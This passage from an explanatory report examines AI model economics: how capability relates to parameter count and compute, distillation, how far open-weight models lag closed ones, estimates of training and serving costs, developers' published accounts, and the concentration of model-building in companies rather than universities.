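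This result is more reliable than Li's size estimates. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the test on the first version of the data, which had 96 models. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out the models used to set the difficulty levels, and scored wrong answers in two ways. The trend stayed close to zero each time. They disagree with Li only about what the result means. Li says it disproves the densing law, but Xiao and colleagues never claimed that the law covered recall of rare facts.

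Li also estimated how fast scores on other tests had risen among models of the same size:

| Test | Models | Gain at a fixed size, in percentage points per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

Developers published these scores, except those from Li's own test, and the SimpleQA sample is very small. Test-time compute probably also explains part of the gain on GPQA Diamond. Even so, gains are fastest on the tests that need the most reasoning, and there are almost none on the two purely factual tests.

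Li's explanation is that skills can be compressed but arbitrary facts can't. A model that has learned how to do long division can divide any two numbers, so a better way of learning the procedure frees parameters for other uses. But the year a provincial university opened can't be worked out from anything else a model has learned. If the year lies between 1500 and 2025, specifying it takes about 9 bits, because there are 526 possible years and 2⁹ is 512. At two to four bits per parameter, the date takes up between two and five parameters, whatever the model's design.

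The argument sets a limit on how many facts a model can hold, but it doesn't show that models have reached that limit. A model below the limit could learn more facts from better training. The flat trend suggests that this hasn't happened much, although refusals may hide some of the facts that newer models have learned.

Larger models should therefore keep their advantage longest on questions they have to answer from memory. A search tool removes much of that advantage, as it did in the Japanese finance exams.

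### Less compute for the same score

Training compute is another measure of a model's size, besides parameters. Mertens and colleagues also looked for the model trained with the least compute that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guesses. Among the major developers, that minimum fell by a factor of 50, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, between January 2023 and early 2025 at the latest. They attribute the reduction in about equal parts to methods that spread through the field and to methods specific to individual companies.

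The fall was at least sixfold a year, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Epoch AI reached that figure differently, by separating the effects of compute and software on frontier models' scores.

When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. They mention this figure without showing the analysis, and it is probably inflated. Searching a large sample for the model that used the least compute will tend to turn up one whose compute is understated or whose developer trained it for the test. The figure also leaves out the compute used for any stronger model whose outputs went into the training data, and the 15% threshold is low.

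Prices have fallen at a similar rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares what it cost to run whole benchmarks at different dates and finds that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. That fall reflects better chips and stronger competition as well as better models. The price of matching GPT-3.5 fell faster. Xiao and colleagues report that a million tokens from a model at least that good cost $20 in December 2022 and 7.5 cents in August 2024.

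### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI provides the most direct evidence on small models. It compared the best models of up to 40 billion parameters, which fit on a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, with the best models of any kind. The small models matched the leaders of 6 to 12 months earlier, depending on the benchmark. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. Given Li's results, the lag is probably also longer for questions that depend on obscure facts.

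Measurements of the lag between open-weight and closed models are more common. The usual method is to take the best open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this with the Artificial Analysis index. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used tests of hacking skills, and Epoch AI has used several kinds of test.

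| Source and date | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly, from photographs | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |

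These figures don't form a trend, because they come from different tests. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag grew slightly between the two measurements, while AISI found a shorter lag than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. The lag also changes with each release. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 had become the first closed model to pass that score in June, so by this method Kimi K3 was at most two months behind.

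A model can be only a few months behind the leading models and still be much less capable. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. But in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

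The same thing happens on general tests. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Three days after K2.6 came out, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, about eight points higher. The best closed models have recently gained 14 points a year, so they take about seven months to gain eight points. The uncertainty ranges of K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap, so the difference is approximate.

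None of the figures in the table measures how quickly small models catch up. The open-weight models that come closest to catching up, such as K2.6 and K3, are very large. Moonshot narrowed the gap partly by building a bigger model, so its progress is little evidence that size has stopped mattering.

### How much comes from distillation

A developer that is behind can save a great deal of work by distillation, or training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to predict that text. The new model thus gets worked examples of reasoning that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error. Companies also distill their own models, as Meta did with Behemoth.

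Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company relied on another company's model to build its own. Li looked for shared mistakes, because two unrelated models that both get an obscure question wrong almost never give the same wrong answer. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, however, gave the same wrong answer as each of four other companies' models in 36 to 50% of such cases, as would be expected if Baidu had trained it on a mixture of their outputs. Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5 Pro in 7 of 22 cases, but Grok 4, from the American company xAI, matched GPT-5 in 8 of 21. Li considers neither number large enough to rule out an innocent explanation. Benjamin and Lawrence add that Li's grading favours the style of some companies' models, which could distort comparisons between companies.

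There is also evidence that distillation is less effective than it sounds. Xiao and colleagues compared several smaller models with the larger ones they were made from, either by distillation or by removing parameters. Only one, Google's Gemma-2-9B, had a higher density than its original. They suspect that the others weren't trained for long enough. The models date from 2024 and were made by companies with full access to the originals, so the result may not apply to a company that can only buy answers from a rival's model.

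The public evidence therefore doesn't show how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation and how much from their own methods and larger models. The more the followers rely on distillation, the more a leader can lengthen its lead by keeping its best model to itself, as Anthropic largely did with Mythos Preview.

### The argument that cheap models will converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that money will eventually buy very little advantage at all. They imagine two developers who each start with $1,000 of training compute, about 10²⁰ FLOP. The leader multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year, and the follower, whose models they call "meek", never spends more than $1,000. Both benefit equally from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each unit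 of compute do 2.8 times as much. After t years,

follower's effective compute = 10²⁰ × (1.4 × 2.8)^t

leader's effective compute = 10²⁰ × (1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^t

Each developer's loss then follows a scaling law of the Chinchilla type:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × (effective compute)^−0.155

The 1.7 is the floor, like E in the Chinchilla formula. Putting in the numbers gives the following:

| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
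|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

At first the leader's extra money removes a lot of loss, so the gap opens. After a few years the leader is close to the floor and has little left to gain, while the follower keeps improving on shared progress alone. The gap is widest when both are improving at the same speed, which happens after

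ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

where 14 and 3.92 are the yearly growth factors of the two developers' effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues date the start of the $1,000 race to 2017. For a budget like GPT-2's, in 2019, they put the widest gap in the early to middle 2020s.

The gap closes even sooner for people who only want to use a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a user can afford to run grows ninefold a year. A model ten times larger normally takes a hundred times as much compute to train, so the training compute behind the models a user can afford to run grows even faster than their size, until the user can afford to run the best model. This assumes that someone has trained that model and lets others use it.

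The growth in spending is realistic for now. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put yearly growth in compute spending at four times for Anthropic and three times for OpenAI in November 2026, although those totals include much more than single training runs. The last row of the table shows that this growth can't continue for long. But that hardly affects the conclusion, because a leader so close to the floor loses little if its spending stops growing.

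Diminishing returns are also well supported, though it is uncertain how quickly returns diminish. Gundlach and colleagues take an exponent of 0.057 from the 2020 scaling laws, and with that value the gap keeps widening for nine or ten years before it narrows.

The assumption that developers share their methods matters much more. If the leader keeps all its algorithmic progress secret, the follower gains only from better chips. With everything else unchanged, the gap then peaks at 0.55 after almost six years, and 0.30 remains after twenty. Reality is somewhere between full sharing and complete secrecy. The shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured works out at about 3.5 times a year, faster than the 2.8 assumed here, but they also found large advantages specific to single companies. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish little about their methods, so past rates of sharing may be a poor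 guide to future ones.

A small gap in loss also probably doesn't mean a small gap in usefulness. On OpenAI's private code, loss fell by only about 0.23 in total from GPT-3.5 to models that could solve open problems in mathematics. That is close to the largest gap in the table, though it was measured on different text. OpenAI's o3, which used reinforcement learning and long reasoning, far outscored GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their argument may fail for models that learn from their own attempts, since such models can go beyond imitating human text.

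Long tasks also enlarge small differences. If one model gets 99% of steps right and another 99.9%, they score almost the same on a test of single steps. On a 100-step job where any mistake means failure, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%. When Gundlach and colleagues required several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasted longer. They add that a slight edge can decide most contests when models compete directly.

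They also calculate how many tokens of human-written text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts the text better, if the observer could see the probabilities both models give each token. For a 5% chance of error, the number is 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. They take the rise in this number as a sign that the two models are becoming indistinguishable. But by the table's figures, it rises only from 13 tokens when the gap is widest to about 80 in year 15, so a paragraph would still be enough.

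The data on real models are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had quickly closed in on the best models' MMLU-Pro scores, although some narrowing is inevitable as the leaders approach the maximum score. When they compared open-weight models by parameter count, a rough proxy for training budget, the gap was constant or growing. The evidence that good models become cheap to use is therefore stronger than the evidence that a small budget can train one.

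### Catching up with a moving leader

A developer can stay four months behind the leader for years without ever taking the lead. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes open models as in perpetual catch-up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Many people, including the newsletter's author, still pay for the most capable model even as open ones improve.

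Better methods help the leading developers as well as those catching up. A developer that can get the same score with half the parameters can also apply the method to a model of the original size and get a higher score. Mertens and colleagues attribute much of the progress at a fixed, low score to better methods, but a smaller share of the progress at the top.

In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B nearly matched GLM-5.2, June's best open-weight model, with one twenty-eighth of the total parameters. That is a much faster reduction in size than the densing law predicts, and it made a model about as good as GLM-5.2 far cheaper to run. But by then K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2, and the leading closed models were even further ahead. A company that wanted to lead still had to beat models whose developers were spending several times more on compute each year.

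## What it costs to train and run a leading model

In 2024 and 2025, the final training run of a strong open-weight model cost about $5 million in chip time. The leading companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. Larger models account for part of the difference, but the yearly figures also include experiments, unreleased models and running models for customers.

### From operations to dollars

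Few developers publish what a training run cost. Anyone who knows its training compute can estimate the cost in two steps:

chip-hours = training compute / (useful FLOP per second × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

A chip's useful speed is its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation, the share of that peak that the training run achieves. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training, so at 40% utilisation it does about 4 × 10¹⁴. At that speed, Kimi K2's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same speed and price, that would take 347 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million.

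These inputs are debatable. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used this method to estimate the cost of two Chinese companies' models, assuming a utilisation of 15 to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. K2's run costs $3.6 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $17 million at 15% and $3.00. The table shows Grok 4's cost with one assumption changed at a time.

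| Assumption | Estimated cost of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|
| 40% utilisation, $2 an hour | $690 million |
| 20% utilisation | $1.4 billion |
| $3 an hour | $1.0 billion |
| Eight-bit numbers, which make the chip about 1.5 times as fast | $450 million |
| Three times as much training compute | $2.1 billion |
| Half the compute spent on reinforcement learning, at 10% utilisation | $1.7 billion |

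The last row matters more as developers do more reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes out many attempts, and the chips are idle for much of that time while data arrives from memory, so an operation costs several times as much as one in pre-training. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact ratio. Denain and Wu put chip utilisation in reinforcement learning at 5 to 20% in their main text but at 1 to 10% in their appendix.

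DeepSeek published the chip-hours it used to train DeepSeek-V3, so we can check the method against them. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives 2.3 million chip-hours, while DeepSeek reported 2.8 million. That error hardly matters, because the training compute for closed models is itself an estimate and may be wrong by much more.

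### How costs grew up to GPT-4

The hourly price depends on whether a developer rents its chips or owns them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates training costs both ways. It builds on the 2024 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly report, which had estimated these costs from rental prices, and accounts for hardware, energy and staff in more detail. It covers 41 models released up to 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out.

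For a developer that owns its chips, they counted electricity and the value that the chips lose during the run. Chips lose value because newer ones do more for the same money. At the rate Cottier and colleagues assumed, a chip is worth 28% less after a year. The hardware cost of a run is then roughly

value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss before compounding. If a chip is worth $30,000 with its share of the server and the network, it costs about $1.10 an hour.

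Estimates based on public rental prices were about twice as high. Cottier and colleagues prefer the lower figures for frontier models because most of the developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. But those figures cover only the hours that a run used, so they exclude the cost of chips standing idle between runs. They also leave out buildings, interest on loans and the price of data.

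The cost of these runs, estimated by the ownership method, grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices grew at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. GPT-4's final run was the most expensive at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Chips made up an average of 44% of the cost across the models, the rest of the servers 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%.

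The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated cost of any one model, because an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change the growth rate. For a single model trained on Nvidia-type chips, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. The range is wider for Google's models because Google doesn't sell the chips it trains on, so they have no market price.

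Only two developers had published enough to check the estimates against actual costs. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, its attempt to reproduce GPT-3, records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the ownership method $0.7 million. BLOOM, a model of similar size from an international research project, cost about $1.2 million if the final run's share of the budget matched its share of the project's energy use. The rental method gave $2 million and the ownership method somewhat under $1 million. Neither method was far outside the stated uncertainty, but both models are small by today's standards and neither came from a secretive company.

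These figures spread the price of the hardware over its useful life, but a developer must first acquire the hardware, which costs far more. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the machines behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the training run. Training a leading model on a much smaller cluster would take too long. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in under two months. Training Grok 4 on the same number of chips, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second each, would take more than 19 years.

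Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre owned by xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, is at the other extreme. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in ten days if a single run could use all of it. Data centres on this scale cost tens of billions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, one that draws a gigawatt of power typically costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

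### Has a training run cost a billion dollars yet?

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Multiplying GPT-4's $40 million by 2.4 for each of the 3.8 years between GPT-4 and that date gives $1.1 billion. The low and high ends of their growth-rate range give $560 million and $2.3 billion. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year.

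Amodei's date was too early, at least for OpenAI. According to Denain and Wu, the final training runs for the models funded by OpenAI's 2024 spending, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total.

The forecast for 2027 is harder to judge. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates for the most expensive training run to date, calculated by the ownership method. By July 2026 the record had risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. A tenfold rise from GPT-4's $40 million gives $400 million, whereas the 2024 trend implied about $740 million by that month. Grok 4 fits the lower figure, since it cost about $700 million at rental prices and so perhaps $350 million by the ownership method.

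On this evidence, costs have only doubled each year since GPT-4. Yet Epoch AI's own trend, updated in November 2026, shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year and that chips' computing power per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year, which together imply a similar rate of cost growth, about 3.4-fold (5 ÷ 1.49). If costs had grown 3.5-fold a year since GPT-4, the most expensive training run would have passed $2 billion by the summer of 2026.

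The two can differ because a chart of the record includes only runs whose cost outsiders can estimate. If a company keeps the size of its most expensive run secret, the record doesn't change. The forecast has therefore probably come true, or nearly so, but no public estimate confirms it. The leading companies can certainly afford to spend a billion dollars. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

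### What the price of the final run leaves out

DeepSeek-V3 became famous in early 2025 as the model that cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The figure is reasonable for what it covers, and the method above would give nearly the same result. But DeepSeek wrote that it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each, including servers and networking.

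Final runs were also cheap at some American companies. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The model came out in February 2025 and was one of the strongest of its time, yet its final run cost about as much as GPT-4's had more than two years earlier. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total spending for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's projections, and a $50 million run would be about half a percent of that.

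Denain and Wu calculated how much of the compute that companies buy for research and development goes into the final training runs of released models. They had an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company and period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
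|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

OpenAI and Z.ai each spent about a tenth of their budgets on final training runs, though OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times Z.ai's. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, text generated for training, basic research and models the companies never released.

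MiniMax's higher share is uncertain because much of it comes from a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, though that is a lower limit because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Z.ai's share may be below 12.3%, since its figure for total spending omits the machines it owns. Final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

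If DeepSeek divided its compute as these two companies did, the research behind V3 would have cost $25 to $45 million in chip time, instead of $5.6 million.

Cottier and colleagues had assumed much less spending on experiments. They took total compute to be 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a middle value of 2.2, whereas Denain and Wu's shares imply 4 to 10 times. There was little older evidence. Smaller versions accounted for at least 14% of the compute for GPT-3 and about 63% for BLOOM, and Meta's team put the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of its main run. The lower multiple also covers work on only one model, while the higher one covers everything a company tried in a year. A company that wants to stay in the lead has to pay for its failures too, so the higher multiple is the better guide to its budget.

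Staff are the other large cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, including experiments and salaries. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the total, hardware for 47 to 64% and energy for 2 to 6%. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of named contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development from $4 million to $90 million.

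The staff figures rest on rough assumptions. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on the model and cost about $330,000 a year. Much of that pay was company shares. If the shares are excluded, staff costs fall to between 19 and 33% of the total.

OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research compute for the final training of released models, so much of the advantage of a large budget is the ability to try more ideas. A company could use those experiments to find a better way to build a model no larger than its rivals'. A competitor that learns which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but they consider three companies too few to settle the question.

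### Company accounts for 2025 and 2026

Accounts give firmer totals than estimates do, although they usually combine training with serving. In October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files before it sells shares on an American exchange. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the main figures:

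| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |

Anthropic spent about $17 billion on operations in the first half of 2026, a little over half of it on compute, and had an operating loss of $693 million. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing financial instruments such as convertible notes, rather than from the cost of its models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the revaluation to the rise in the company's share value.

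Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was larger than its bill for the whole first half, and 23 times the $433 million it spent in all of 2023. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute in the coming years.

According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. If the company kept those proportions and, like OpenAI in 2024, put about a tenth of its training budget into final runs, it would have spent nearly $600 million on them in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it could pay for a billion-dollar run every five or six months. Both proportions may have changed, but on these assumptions Anthropic could easily afford such a run.

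OpenAI spends more. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That puts compute spending in 2025 at about $17 billion, close to the amount paid to Microsoft. The match is only approximate, since OpenAI has other suppliers and may pay Microsoft for other things.

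Customers now cover much of these bills. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates annual revenue by extending recent sales to a full year. By August 2026, this gave over $40 billion for OpenAI and a reported $65 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic was therefore earning more than it spent on compute, while OpenAI's planned compute spending still exceeded its sales. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share.

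### Serving a model with trillions of parameters

An organisation that can't afford to train a large model can download one, but still has to run it. Each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes half a byte in Moonshot's four-bit format, so the model occupies 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 18 chips. Since these chips usually come in servers of eight, a user would need three servers, or 24 chips. The remaining half terabyte holds the model's record of each conversation in progress. With eight bits per parameter, K3 would fill 35 chips, and with 16 bits it would fill 70. Newer chips have more memory, so a user would need fewer, but each costs more.

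The mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic much more than the memory. The 104 billion parameters that K3 uses for one token take up 52 gigabytes and would fit on a single H100. But the next token may go to different experts, so the chips have to hold all of them.

At $2 an hour each, 24 chips cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year. One person using them to generate 62 tokens a second, K3's speed at launch, would get 223,000 tokens an hour. That works out to $215 per million tokens, 14 times Moonshot's price of $15. About 15 people would have to generate text at the same time, without pause, to bring the cost down to that price.

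A busy provider spends less per token because each read of the parameters from memory serves many users. The arithmetic is cheap by comparison and would cost about 30 cents per million K3 tokens at the speed and price assumed for training. Large providers keep their chips busy by spreading the experts over many more chips than they need to store the model. DeepSeek served V3 using groups of 32 chips to process prompts and groups of at least 320 to generate answers, although nine or ten chips could have held the parameters.

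Free weights therefore help most when an organisation has steady demand or rents from a provider with steady demand. A small group with occasional questions will usually pay less by buying tokens, even from the company that released the weights. Running its own copy makes sense if the group needs to keep its data private or change the model. A smaller model is much easier to fit in memory, since 27 billion parameters take up less than 14 gigabytes at four bits each.

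### What different budgets buy

The formula for training costs works at any scale. The table applies it at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, and covers only one successful run.

| Purpose | Example | Chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt an open model | 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1 billion tokens | about $70 |
| Train a small model from scratch | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens (the Chinchilla ratio) | about $11,000 |
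| Train a small model that is competitive for its size | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | about $1 million |
| Train a strong open-weight model | Kimi K2 | about $4 million |
| Train one of the largest models of 2025 | Grok 4 | about $700 million |

Actual training costs are higher than the table's figures. Meta reported using 1.46 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 8B, a model like the one in the third row, which would cost nearly $3 million at the same price per chip-hour. Chip time for fine-tuning costs so little that people and data make up nearly all of the expense, and a university group or a small company can repeat it many times. The same is true of small models trained at the Chinchilla ratio, but these are useful mainly for research, because free models of the same size were trained on nearly 100 times as much text.

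Developing a strong open-weight model costs much more than its $4 million training run. MiniMax and Z.ai spent between $140 million and $220 million a year on research compute, excluding staff pay, according to figures that end in 2025. Z.ai later released GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June 2026, presumably on a larger budget.

Developing leading AI models costs billions of dollars. The closest public figure for this cost, excluding serving the models, is the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on training in 2025. If training took the same share of Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026, its training spending that quarter would equal more than $20 billion a year. Z.ai's research compute for a whole year cost less than a third as much as training Grok 4. Anthropic now spends more than Grok 4's training cost on compute every week.

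## Universities and companies compared

No university can spend on that scale, but universities still write most AI research. In 2024 they produced 68.1% of AI papers and companies produced 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Companies, however, build most notable models. Of the 95 that Epoch AI's database listed for 2025, companies built 87, universities built one, companies and universities built five together, and other kinds of organisation built two.

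Universities also write most of the papers about large models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws on papers on foundation models from eight leading conferences. Foundation models are general-purpose models, such as GPT and Llama, that people adapt to many tasks. The study assigns each paper to its senior author's institution.

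| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 68.1% | 11.5% |
| Foundation-model papers, 2022 to 2024 | 4,851 | 1,425 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 1 | 87 |
| First jobs of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada, 2024 | 145 | 288 |

Most of the foundation-model papers study or adapt existing models. Only 13.3% of the papers concern pre-training, while 36.1% concern later training and 48.7% concern inference. They use Meta's Llama models most often, so much of this research depends on companies building models and releasing their weights.

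Epoch AI's selection rules somewhat exaggerate the companies' share of notable models, because a model can qualify by being expensive. The totals also change as Epoch AI adds models. The printed report lists 50 notable models from American developers in 2025, but its web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, lists 59. Neither problem is large enough to explain a ratio of 87 to one.

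### Size and top scores in the same hands

The share of the ten biggest AI models built by companies rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, with both figures averaged over three years. In 2021, companies' models for ImageNet, a test in which a model names what a photograph shows, had on average 29 times as many parameters as universities' models.

Companies also came to hold the top scores more often. On 20 benchmarks, from machine translation to robotics, a company had the best model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020 to early 2023. The change was greatest on some of the older tests. For example, on a test of whether a model can tell if a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, universities led 77% of the time until 2017, but companies led all the time from 2020.

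The organisations that build the largest models also hold most of the top scores, but this does not show that model size is the reason. The figures would look the same if a top score depended only on the skill of the team, and companies both hired the best teams and bought the most chips.

The dates also give some reason for doubt, because companies already led these benchmarks most of the time before 2017, although they had built only about a ninth of the largest models in 2010. The figures count a company's joint project with a university as a company lead, so university researchers helped build some of the models behind the 91%. The figures also don't record whether the best model on a benchmark was the largest one entered.

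The most obvious alternative explanation is that skilled people have moved to companies. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs at companies, compared with almost 70% in 2020. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to American employment data to track 42,000 AI researchers, including established ones, over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, according to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

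Pay is a large part of the reason. Over the same period, the pay needed to be in the top 1% of earners rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The people who leave also tend to be those universities would most like to keep. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model of who moves to industry, based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move the following year than researchers ten years in with average citations.

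Industry's share of new PhDs has since fallen, from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Companies hired about as many in both years (280 and 288), but there were more graduates, and the number who took university jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI takes this as evidence against a "brain drain". The figures are good evidence about first jobs, but they don't show whether the most sought-after researchers will stay at universities once they are well known.

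Companies also have an advantage in data and engineering. A company that runs a search engine or a social network collects data that no university has. Training a large model requires splitting it across many chips and keeping the run going when some fail. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, point out that this takes dedicated staff, whereas PhD students usually work alone or in small teams.

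### Which universities and which topics lost ground

Not all universities lost ground. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, some on AI and some on other subjects. They treated 2012 as a natural experiment because the winners of that year's ImageNet contest showed that neural networks trained on graphics chips (GPUs) worked much better than other methods, which few people had expected. Ahmed and Wahed used the conferences on other subjects to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without this result, and compared the estimate with the actual number.

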